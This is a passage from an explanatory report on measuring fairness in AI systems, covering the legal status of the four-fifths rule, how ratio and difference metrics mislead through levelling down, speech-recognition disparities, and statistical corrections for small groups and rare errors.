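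On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. The office objected that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent, which pushes employers to make decisions by race to protect themselves. It would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would still allow statistics as one piece of evidence of intent, so selection rates would keep some role in court.

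Other agencies followed:

- The government's personnel office, OPM, issued an interim rule that removes references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.
- The Labor Department rescinded a group of regulations for federal contractors that included its copy of the guidelines. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) gives October 26, 2026 as the effective date.
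- The EEOC listed the guidelines among the rules it plans to rescind, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October 2026 it had sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The EEOC has its own copy of the four-fifths rule, which is awaiting withdrawal, although HR Daily Advisor describes the Labor Department's copy as the only one in federal regulations. The withdrawal proposal had only been sent for review, so the rule was then still formally in the EEOC's regulations, though federal agencies had largely stopped using it.

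Withdrawal wouldn't end disparate impact claims. Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring them. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants therefore still has a legal reason to compare selection rates, and Bloomberg Government cautions employers against reading the June opinion as permission to stop.

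### When a high ratio is the bad one

The 80% threshold assumes that people want the outcome being counted. Job applicants want to be selected, so a low ratio is bad for the group on top. Borrowers don't want a model to predict that they will default, and there a low ratio is good news. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, had to handle both kinds of outcome. The study applies a Fairlearn tool that adjusts the decision thresholds for each group in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. Three of them compare a fixed pair of groups before and after the adjustment. These are the results for one type of model, gradient boosting:

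| Data | Model predicts | Groups in the ratio | Ratio before | Ratio after | Largest gap between groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | Minority over majority | 0.643 | 0.957 | 35.1 and 3.0 points |
| Consumer loans | Default | Lowest income quarter over highest | 2.778 | 0.973 | 2.4 and 1.8 points |
| Agricultural loans | Default | Partnerships over corporations | 0.653 | 1.042 | 0.9 and 3.1 points |

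The law school and agricultural ratios both start near 0.65, below the 0.8 line, but only the law school ratio shows a disadvantage for the first-named group. Minority law students were less likely to get a favourable prediction, while partnerships were less likely than corporations to get an unfavourable one. An auditor who flags every ratio below 0.8 as harm to the first-named group would wrongly conclude that the model harmed partnerships. Narla interprets each ratio according to its outcome, and uses 0.8 only as a research convention because the US law on equal access to credit doesn't contain the four-fifths rule.

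The ratio in the consumer loan example also depends on whether we count predicted defaults or predicted repayments. Before the adjustment, the model predicted default 2.778 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. If the 2.4-point gap is also between those two quarters, their predicted default rates were about 3.8% and 1.4%. The shares predicted to repay were then about 96.2% and 98.6%, a ratio of 0.98, so predictions that fail a ratio test badly on defaults would pass it easily on repayments.

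After the adjustment the default ratio was 0.973, close to 1, but the gap between groups had narrowed only from 2.4 to 1.8 points. The ratio fell because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from under 4%, although only about 20% of borrowers in the data had defaulted. Part of that rise may have come from the tool also choosing thresholds to maximise a different accuracy measure, and Narla didn't separate the two effects. In the agricultural data the ratio moved close to 1 while the largest gap more than tripled, as predicted defaults rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business.

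## How a system that is poor for everyone can score as fair

No error rate can exceed 100%, so if the best-served group's error rate is b, the max-to-min ratio can be at most 1/b. This limit falls as b rises. A system that fails 30% of its best-served group can't score above about 3.3, and one that fails half of that group can't score above 2. System A, with error rates of 0.1% and 1.0%, scores 10, which is worse than any system whose lowest error rate is above 10% can score.

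Suppose an update made system B, whose ratio is 1.2, fail everyone in its worst-served group. Its ratio would rise to 3.3, still only a third of A's, even though A is right for 99% of its worst-served group.

The success ratio isn't limited in this way. For the broken version of B it would be 0, the worst possible score.

### Improving the score by doing harm

Suppose the developer of system A raises the best-served group's error rate from 0.1% to 1.0%. The ratio between the two groups' error rates falls from 10 to 1, which is perfect equality. Nine more people out of every 1,000 in the best-served group get a wrong result, and the other group's results do not improve. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else.

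The absolute difference also ignores how high the error rates are. Levelling A down reduces the difference from 0.9 points to zero, and two groups with 50% error rates have the same difference of zero as two groups with no errors. The relative gaps, the success ratio and the sample-size measure of Ivrissimtzis and colleagues would also score the levelled-down system and the 50% system as fair, because they too only compare the groups' rates with each other.

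If every group's error rate rises by the same proportion, the difference between groups grows but the ratio stays the same. Speech recognition has real examples of this, and of cases where both measures are misleading.

### Speech recognition: weak models with good ratios

Speech recognition is usually evaluated by word error rate, which is the number of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A system that inserts many extra words can score above 100%, so the ceiling of 1/b is not strict here.

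In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems in the United States. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026). That ratio of 1.8 is much smaller than system A's 10. But according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples and in fewer than 2% of the white speakers', so the ratio for transcripts this poor was above 10.

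A more recent comparison has error rates by ethnicity for nine models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, used Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,000 recordings in which Americans from seven ethnic groups read the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. These are the figures for five of the nine:

| Model | Overall error rate | Lowest group | Highest group | Difference, points | Ratio |
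|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 32.2% | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-small | 11.5% | 4.6% | 18.6% | 14.0 | 4.04 |
| Whisper-medium | 8.8% | 3.8% | 12.4% | 8.6 | 3.28 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12.1% | 6.8 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7% | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.03 |

By ratio, wav2vec2 is the fairest of the nine models, but it is also by far the least accurate. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes fewer errors for Black speakers than wav2vec2 makes for any group, yet its ratio is nearly twice as high. The ceiling on error rates also limits wav2vec2's ratio. Even if it got every word wrong for Black speakers, its ratio would be 3.8, still below Whisper-small's 4.04.

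Ginjala and colleagues call wav2vec2's result "low-accuracy parity". They chose the ratio as their fairness measure because it doesn't depend on scale, but they recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside it. But weak models don't always get good ratios. Whisper-small is the second least accurate of the nine models and has the worst ratio.

Differences between models can have many causes. For example, wav2vec2 was trained on recordings quite unlike those in Fair-Speech. Damaging the input while keeping the model and speakers the same is a cleaner test. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall error rate rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. The ratios across ethnic groups fell by between 21% and 64% for all nine models, so every model scored as fairer. Other kinds of damage had the opposite effect. Inserting silence into a quarter of each recording's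 length raised Whisper-small's ratio across accents from 3.2 to 15, because the model made far more errors on African accents and hardly any more on Canadian ones.

Kolluri and colleagues damaged the model itself. They removed layers from the part of a speech system that processes audio, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, and retrained the part that connects it to the language model each time. These are the results for their largest model on Fair-Speech:

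| Layers removed | Asian speakers' error rate | Black speakers' error rate | Difference, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 22.2% | 42.8% | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

With eight layers removed, the system gets about half of Black speakers' words wrong, yet its ratio is slightly better than the intact system's. The difference nearly doubles, so it is the right warning in this case. On the smallest model, the ratio fell from 2.03 to 1.13, close to equality, when the overall error rate was above the researchers' 40% limit for usability.

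Improving the system had the reverse effect. At every depth, a light form of retraining called LoRA lowered the overall error rate (from 21.6% to 17.7% for the intact model) but raised the ratio, because the groups that were already well served improved more.

The difference was misleading in another comparison from the same study. Removing layers narrowed the gap between age groups, but only because the oldest speakers, who started with the highest error rate, got worse more slowly than everyone else. Kolluri and colleagues describe this as levelling down. They used a single training run per setting. On a second English dataset, Common Voice, the ratio between accents hardly changed.

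*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) cautions that Fair-Speech has too few speakers in some groups, and reports that native English speakers do slightly worse than average on it while several non-native groups do better. Ginjala and colleagues found the same pattern and attributed it to the mix of speakers, since the native English speakers in the data are disproportionately Black and Native American. The exact ratios may therefore be unreliable, though the blanked-audio and layer-removal results compare the same speakers before and after each change.

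### A bias score of almost zero

The most extreme case comes from Dutch. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested five models on five groups of speakers talking to a machine. One way they scored bias was to average the gaps between these groups and a reference group of native adults, recorded in telephone conversations. Here are two of the models:

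| Speakers | Whisper small | Model trained on altered Dutch speech |
|---|---|---|
| Native adults (reference) | 54.1% | 19.9% |
| Children | 54.5% | 38.4% |
| Teenagers | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Non-native teenagers | 59.3% | 50.5% |
| Non-native adults | 73.1% | 54.4% |
| Older adults | 50.9% | 37.2% |
| Average gap to reference, points | 1.6 | 21.5 |
| Average relative gap to reference | 0.03 | 1.08 |

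The second model is better for every group, usually by more than 10 points. Whisper small still gets a nearly perfect bias score, on both the difference and the relative gap, because it gets more than half the words wrong for the reference group too. Averaging also improves its score because groups that do better than the reference cancel out groups that do worse.

Measuring from the group with the lowest error rate instead of a fixed reference avoids the cancelling but does not solve the underlying problem. The second model's training data included copies of the recordings that the researchers had sped up, slowed down or partly masked. It had a lower error rate for all five groups than the same model trained without those copies. But the rate fell by 12 points for teenagers, who already had the lowest rate, and by only 5 for non-native adults. The average gap to the lowest group rose from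 13.2 to 18.7 points, and the average relative gap from 0.34 to 0.71. Patel and colleagues recommend the relative gap to the lowest group, but on their own data it would favour the model trained without the copies, which was worse for all five groups.

### Fairness methods that level down

The weak scores so far have been accidents of measurement, but levelling down can also happen because someone trains or tunes a system to make the groups equal. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that this is the normal result of how the field enforces fairness. They are referring to losses to one group that are not needed for the other group's gain.

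Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can first relabel the Black patients it is least sure about from low risk to high risk. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, more relabelling would reduce accuracy too much. Many fairness methods then close the remaining gap by switching some white patients from high risk to low risk. As a result, more cancers among white patients go undetected, and no Black patient benefits.

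A system that is poor for everyone can score as fair because a fairness rule usually requires two groups' numbers to match but doesn't specify the level. A method that enforces the rule uses the level that reduces accuracy least, which means changing the predictions the model is least confident about in both groups. Raising the worse-served group all the way to the other's level would reduce accuracy more, because it would mean changing predictions the model is fairly sure of.

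Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn's guide under three equality rules, after letting the model grow complex enough to treat the groups differently. They also ran a credit example from AI Fairness 360. Each time, the method reached near-equality partly by lowering the better-off group's performance. They concede that a drop alone doesn't prove needless harm, since some of it may have been needed for the other group to gain. Readers can't tell from the usual reports, which give only the gap between the two groups' rates. They also cite an analysis by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for computer vision lowered the average share of cases caught in every group.

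An older example comes from outside computing. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. The closures were formally equal because they applied to everyone, but Black residents still had no public pool.

### Can levelling down be justified?

Someone who values equality for its own sake above everything else can accept levelling down, but few philosophers hold that view. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow two better defences. The first is that levelling down can remove an entrenched privilege, such as the oversized budget of men's college sports, when nobody can afford to extend it to everyone. The second is that it can serve as protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody while the state's ban on same-sex marriage was in dispute, which put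 pressure on the state to extend the right. A developer could similarly hold back a system's accuracy for the majority until it works for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that such reasons rarely apply in machine learning, where developers almost never offer any justification. That seems plainly right for cancer detection, which is not a scarce good to divide up.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that limited resources may make some levelling down unavoidable. If a clinic can offer only 100 follow-up appointments, giving one more to one group means giving one fewer to another. This doesn't contradict Mittelstadt and colleagues, who object to losses that benefit no one, but it means that a fall in one group's rate doesn't by itself show that a method is flawed.

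Another possible solution is to equalise something better than an error rate, such as the share of people above some decent minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that the risk remains as long as the rule is equality between groups, since a method could satisfy it by lowering that share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests also requiring that no group end up worse off than it would be without any fairness rule. For system A, both groups would then have to reach 0.1%, which may be impossible. The added condition prevents the harm, but it gives developers no guidance when they can't achieve equality.

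Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the equality target with a minimum standard that every group must meet, which they call levelling up. The fairness toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) implements this. In one example on skin images, the user asks for the most accurate classifier that correctly identifies at least 70% of the positive cases in each group.

The problem has since appeared in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta had to reduce demographic disparities in who sees certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the disparities as the settlement measured them, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's metrics did not require Meta to keep the total number of views from falling.

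### Adding the worst-served group to the formula

In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) tried to build a single measure that would detect levelling down. They studied intersectional groups, which combine attributes such as age, sex and race. With dozens of such groups, a method can harm the best-served or worst-served group and barely change overall accuracy.

Their starting point was an existing measure, differential fairness, which is the logarithm of the best group's success rate divided by the worst group's. They give two models as an illustration. One has success rates of 50% and 60%, the other 65% and 95%. The second is better for both groups, but differential fairness prefers the first. Their replacement is a weighted average of the worst group's error rate and a relative term. In this report's notation, with rates as fractions, it is

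IF = α × w + (1 − α) × (b/w),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 and a lower score means a fairer system. They suggest 0.5 by default, 0.75 when errors cost some groups more than others, and 0.25 when equal treatment is the main concern.

There is a mistake somewhere in the relative term. b/w is 1 when the groups are equal and close to 0 when they are very unequal, so a formula in which low scores are good ends up rewarding inequality. The paper's worked example has the ranking of the two models flip at α = 0.81, which happens only if the term is 1 − b/w, the relative gap over the worst-served group's rate. The paper's benchmark tables, on the other hand, match the printed formula. The two versions treat the running examples very differently:

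| System | Error rates | Printed formula, α = 0.5 | With 1 − b/w, α = 0.5 | With 1 − b/w, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% and 1.0% | 0.055 | 0.455 | 0.233 |
| B | 30% and 36% | 0.597 | 0.263 | 0.312 |
| C | 4% and 8% | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.185 |
| A, levelled down | 1.0% and 1.0% | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The printed formula ranks A far ahead of B. Levelling A down would worsen its score, but levelling it up would worsen the score just as much. If both groups had an error rate of 0.1%, the score would be 0.50, about nine times worse than A's present score.

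With 1 − b/w the formula makes more sense, but it does less than the paper's title suggests. At the default weight, B still scores better than A. A overtakes B only when α is above about 0.68, and C only when α is above about 0.85. Levelling A down improves its score at every weight below 1, because w stays the same while the relative gap disappears.

On a dataset of celebrity photos, one fairness method raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-served group and from 36% to 39% for the worst-served. Both groups were worse off, yet differential fairness improved slightly. The new measure worsened from 0.31 to 0.40, which Maheshwari and colleagues take as a sign that it detects levelling down. But when the score is recalculated from those rates with the corrected formula, 1 − b/w, it improves from 0.57 to 0.52 at the default weight. The levelling down is real, because both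 groups' error rates rose, but the corrected formula would have missed it at that weight.

They recommend plotting the score across all values of α, and admit that someone could abuse the freedom to choose the weight. At α = 1 the relative term drops out and the score is just the worst-group error. Levelling A down leaves this score unchanged, because the worst-served group's error rate stays the same, and it improves the score at every other value of α.

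## What few errors and many groups do to a measured ratio

The error rates of systems A, B and C have been exact so far, but a real tester must estimate them from a sample of cases. When errors are rare, the sample contains few of them, and a ratio based on those few can be far from the true one. When there are many groups, the highest and lowest estimated rates can also be far apart by chance, even if the true rates are equal.

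### The interval around a ratio of ten

Suppose a tester runs system A on 1,000 cases from each group and gets exactly the expected results, 1 error in the best-served group and 10 in the worst-served. The measured ratio is 10. To find how far the true ratio could be from that, statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose sampling error is more symmetric. If x₁ and x₂ are the error counts and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of cases, the standard error of the log ratio (its typical sampling error) is approximately

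SE = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂).

For A this is √(1 − 0.001 + 0.1 − 0.001), or about 1.05. The log of 10 is 2.30, so the 95% interval is 2.30 ± 1.96 × 1.05, or about 1.3 to 78 when converted back from logs. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.

| System | Errors per 1,000 | Ratio | 95% interval | Difference, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
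| A | 1 and 10 | 10 | 1.3 to 78 | 0.9 | 0.25 to 1.55 |
| B | 300 and 360 | 1.2 | 1.06 to 1.36 | 6 | 1.9 to 10.1 |
| C | 40 and 80 | 2 | 1.4 to 2.9 | 4 | 1.9 to 6.1 |

The same 11 errors give a fairly precise estimate of A's difference, between a quarter of a point and about one and a half points, but A's ratio could be anywhere from close to 1 to 78.

Nearly all of A's uncertainty comes from the term 1/x₁, which is 1 because the best-served group had a single error. Testing more people in the worst-served group would hardly help, because the interval would still be about 1.4 to 71 even if the tester knew that group's rate exactly. The precision of a ratio depends much more on the number of errors than on the number of cases. With x errors, the relative standard error of a small rate is roughly 1/√x, so knowing a rate to within 20% takes about 100 errors, or about 100,000 cases at a rate of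 0.1%. A would need about 267,000 cases per group for its log-ratio interval to be as narrow as B's.

The same formula applies to the face recognition results in which the ratio for White women and men rose from 1.74 with algorithm 4 to 3.46 with algorithm 5. The first ratio comes from 66 and 38 errors and has an interval of about 1.2 to 2.6, while the second comes from 38 and 11 errors and has an interval of about 1.8 to 6.7. The intervals overlap, so part of the apparent doubling may be chance. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the formula treats each comparison as independent, but each person in that test supplied five images.

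### When the best-served group has no errors

One error more or less in the best-served group changes A's ratio drastically. If the group's true rate is 0.1% and the worst-served group has 10 errors, these are the possible results:

| Errors in the best-served group | Measured ratio | Chance of this count in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined | 37% |
| 1 | 10 | 37% |
| 2 | 5 | 18% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6% |
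| 4 or more | 2.5 or less | 2% |

One more error in the other group would only move the ratio from 10 to 11.

A group with no observed errors can still have a true error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 cases without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. If the worst-served group's true rate is 1.0%, the ratio is then at least 3.3. The rule gives no upper limit for the ratio, because the best-served group's rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

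Testers who need a number anyway often add half an error to each count. Ten errors against none then gives 10.5/0.5, a ratio of 21, which is twice the true value for system A. When the groups are the same size and one has no errors, this correction always gives one more than twice the other group's error count, so a larger test with the same rates gives a larger ratio. It also lowers the ratio in the table's second row from 10 to 7. Other corrections give different ratios, and the choice of correction can affect the result more than the test data do. Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, replace a zero rate with 1.5/n, half the rule-of-three limit, which would give a ratio of 6.7 instead of 21. Medical statisticians face the same problem when nobody in one arm of a trial has the outcome, and *Meta-analysis with zero-event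 studies* compares five ways of correcting for it.

Better methods skip the correction and calculate an interval directly. A score-based interval starts from a candidate ratio, uses a chi-squared test to check whether the observed counts would be surprising if that ratio were true, and keeps every candidate that passes. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumed spread of plausible error rates for each group, and updates it with the counts. A flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible, while Jeffreys' prior puts more weight near 0% and 100%. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method uses exact probabilities instead of an approximation. Here are approximate 95% intervals for the ratio, with 1,000 cases per group:

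| Method | 1 and 10 errors | 0 and 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio formula | 1.3 to 78 | 1.2 to 360, after adding half an error |
| Score-based | 1.7 to 61 | 2.6 upwards, no limit |
| Exact | 1.4 to 430 | 2.2 upwards, no limit |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 1.6 to 47 | 2.5 to 430 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys' prior | 1.8 to 99 | 3.6 to 21,000 |

The intervals agree reasonably well at the lower end but hardly at all at the upper end. When one group has no errors, the upper end of a Bayesian interval comes almost entirely from the prior. The score-based and exact methods then put no upper limit on the ratio, which seems most faithful to the data.

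Statisticians have compared these methods mostly outside fairness testing:

- *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017), which needs the same kind of ratio to compare the chances of extreme weather, lists a score-based method by Koopman as promising and cites simulations in which it did reasonably well.
- In the simulations of *Obtaining Valid Compatibility Intervals for Sequence Symmetry Analyses Utilizing Active Comparators*, a paper on a drug-safety method, a similar score interval contained the true ratio 95.1% of the time, almost exactly the intended 95%. The exact method did worse than the others.
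- *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) reports that critics call exact intervals for a single rate "wastefully conservative", meaning wider than they need to be.
- Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, scored eleven intervals for a single rate on both coverage and width. Jeffreys' prior did best when they gave more weight to extremely low or high rates.

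No statistical method can make up for having too few errors. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that testers should judge a margin of error relative to the size of the rate, and finds that four standard intervals all do poorly by that standard in small samples. The Wilson interval, a common choice for a single rate, gives A's best-served group an error rate between about 0.02% and 0.56%. That range is only about half a percentage point wide, but its upper end is 32 times its lower end, and this uncertainty carries over to any ratio computed from the rate.

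### Bootstrapping a ratio

Many testers get their intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. With system A's single error, 37% of the resamples contain no errors from the best-served group, so the ratio is undefined in those resamples. If the group had no errors in the original test data, its error rate is exactly zero in every resample.

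Schuckers and colleagues simulated this for face recognition. Every group had the same true false non-match rate of 2.5%, and each person made ten attempts. They resampled whole people instead of single attempts, because one person's errors tend to come together. In each resample they recorded how far the group that moved most had strayed from its original estimate, once as a difference and once as a factor. These are the 95th percentiles:

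| People tested | Number of groups | As a difference, points | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 6 | 3.0 | 290 |
| 1,200 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The factor of 290 is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the method as described. Each of the six groups had about 670 attempts, so even a single error is a rate of 0.15%, about a seventeenth of 2.5%. The pattern is still what the formula predicts. With 400 people, going from three groups to six less than doubles the margin for the difference but makes the margin for the ratio useless. With enough errors, the two kinds of interval agree. On a set of mugshots with about 1,500 errors, both showed that the system rejected White people and women significantly more often than people overall.

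### Ten equal groups

Suppose a system has a true error rate of 0.5% for each of ten groups, and a tester runs 1,000 cases from each. The expected count is five errors per group, but by chance the highest count is typically about 9 and the lowest about 2, which gives a max-to-min ratio of about 4.5 with no real disparity. In about one test in fifteen, at least one group has no errors and the ratio is undefined.

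Larger samples help slowly. With 10,000 cases per group, the typical ratio is still about 1.6, and with 100,000 it is about 1.15.

A less accurate system gets a better ratio from the same test. If all ten groups have a true error rate of 30%, the highest and lowest measured rates from 1,000 cases each are typically about 32% and 28%, for a ratio of only 1.16. Both systems are exactly fair, but the ratio makes the one with 60 times as many errors look far fairer. The difference between the highest and lowest rates makes that system look less fair instead, since chance alone produces a gap of about 4.5 points in the inaccurate system and 0.7 points in the accurate one.

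Adding a group can't bring the highest and lowest results closer together, so the expected gap between them can only grow or stay the same. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated this gap in *AgentFairBench*, a test of whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only the name changes. If the noise follows a normal distribution and all groups are equal, the expected gap is 1.13 standard deviations for two groups, 2.53 for six and 3.08 for ten.

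They found this problem in an early draft of their own work, where they compared the spread across six groups with the noise between two runs on identical input. They got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for a substantial disparity, but the expected ratio is 2.25 even with no disparity. The correction is to compare a six-group spread with the spread that noise alone would produce across six groups.

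Rare outcomes make the inflation worse. Morla and colleagues calculated that ten equally treated groups are 2.0 times as likely as two to get differing yes-or-no decisions when "yes" has a 50% chance, and 3.6 times as likely when it has a 10% chance.

Morla and colleagues' corrected measure is itself a ratio, with the model's run-to-run noise in the denominator, and it became unreliable when that noise was close to zero. One model repeated its answers almost exactly in six of the test's settings, so the ratio was large and very uncertain. They marked those settings as degenerate and relied on a randomization test, which needs no denominator. It shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data show a disparity at least as large as the one in the real data.

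### Why measured disparities are too high on average

Noise does more than blur the disparity. It pushes the measured value upwards on average, and Lum and colleagues showed that this happens with every common meta-metric they examined. They looked at six:

- the difference between the highest and lowest group value;
- the ratio of the highest to the lowest;
- the largest gap between any group and the average of all groups;
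- the average gap between the groups and that average;
- the variance, which is the average squared gap (dividing by one less than the number of groups);
- the generalized entropy index, a family of measures from research on economic inequality.

Fairlearn used the first two. AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT toolkit used the entropy index. Lum and colleagues found nobody using the variance for this purpose, but added it because its bias is easy to calculate.

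For their first simulation, they divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. The groups' true performance, for example their accuracy, was evenly spaced between some lower bound and 90%. With a lower bound of 90%, all groups were equal. They drew random results for each group, compared the resulting meta-metrics with their true values, and averaged over 1,000 repetitions. All six meta-metrics came out too high. The overestimate grew with the number of groups because each group got smaller, from 1,000 people with five groups to about 33 with 150.

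Suppose a model is equally fair by age, with 15 groups, and by language, with 40. If people are spread evenly across the groups, the model will usually look less fair by language, because the language groups are smaller and there are more of them. An auditor could easily mistake this for a real difference, and a developer might then retrain the model to fix a disparity that doesn't exist, making it less accurate for everyone.

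The reason is easiest to see when all groups are truly equal. The true disparity is then zero, and random noise can only push the measured rates apart. The variance makes this exact. Each measured rate is the true rate plus noise, and squaring turns noise in either direction into a positive contribution. The expected result is

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups.

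The last term is the bias. For a group with true rate μ and n cases, the sampling variance is μ(1 − μ)/n. If accuracy is 80% and each group has 50 people, this is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. Even if the system treats every group identically, a tester would on average measure this variance between groups, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points.

Lum and colleagues also proved that the two measures based on gaps to the average are biased upwards. They relied on simulation for the difference, the ratio and the entropy index. Those simulations may understate the problem for near-zero error rates, because they used success-like rates of up to 90%. If a model is 90% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people, the ratio of the highest measured accuracy to the lowest stays modest. But in about 40% of tests at least one group would have no errors, so the ratio of the highest error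 rate to the lowest would be undefined.

### The double-corrected variance

The bias in the variance is known, so a tester can subtract it. The tester estimates each group's sampling variance from its measured rate, subtracts the average of these estimates from the measured variance, and replaces any negative result with zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have used it for decades. In simulations by Lum and colleagues, the corrected values centred on the true ones.

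The correction fails when the tester bootstraps it. The original data already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds a second layer of about the same size. The sampling variance of a resampled rate is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

almost twice the original. Subtracting one layer leaves the other, so even the corrected estimate is too high in the resamples. The double-corrected estimator subtracts both. In the example with an accuracy of 80% and 50 people per group, it takes away about 0.0063 instead of 0.0032.

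Lum and colleagues tested all three versions on 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. Their true performance was either 80% for everyone or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. This is how often the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions:

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
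| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

In the first two rows, an auditor using the uncorrected variance would have found a disparity in a perfectly fair system every time, with an interval that seemed to rule out chance. The double-corrected intervals in those rows contain the true variance more than 95% of the time because it is zero, the lowest possible value, so an interval can miss it only by lying entirely above it.

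The real example uses the Adult dataset, which has income and demographic records for 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 87.3% of the people in the test set. They compared five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age. White people made up 86% of the test set, American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%, and the oldest age group 0.1%, or about 15 people. For the true positive rate, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. This result leaves open whether the classifier was fair to the smallest groups. Lum and colleagues caution that a small measured disparity does not guarantee fairness.

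Their estimator also can't correct a max-to-min ratio, and they offer no other correction for the ratio or the difference. With two groups, the variance is half the squared difference, so it ranks systems in the same order as the difference and loses all proportional information. The variance also doesn't identify the worst-served group. The estimator estimates a group's sampling variance as zero whenever the group has no errors. This averages out over many groups, but with only a few, the estimator makes no allowance for noise in the group whose rate is least certain.

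### Tests that take group size into account

Since 2022, most work on this problem has moved from correcting the disparity number to determining what conclusions the data can support about each group. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) extend the earlier argument to combinations of attributes. Three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 groups. Many will contain only a handful of people, and a group of one has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%. They also criticise an earlier remedy that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, because with a tolerance of 0.01, any group below 1% of the population passes no matter how badly the system serves it.

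They propose testing whether every group reaches a minimum level, using the interval

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

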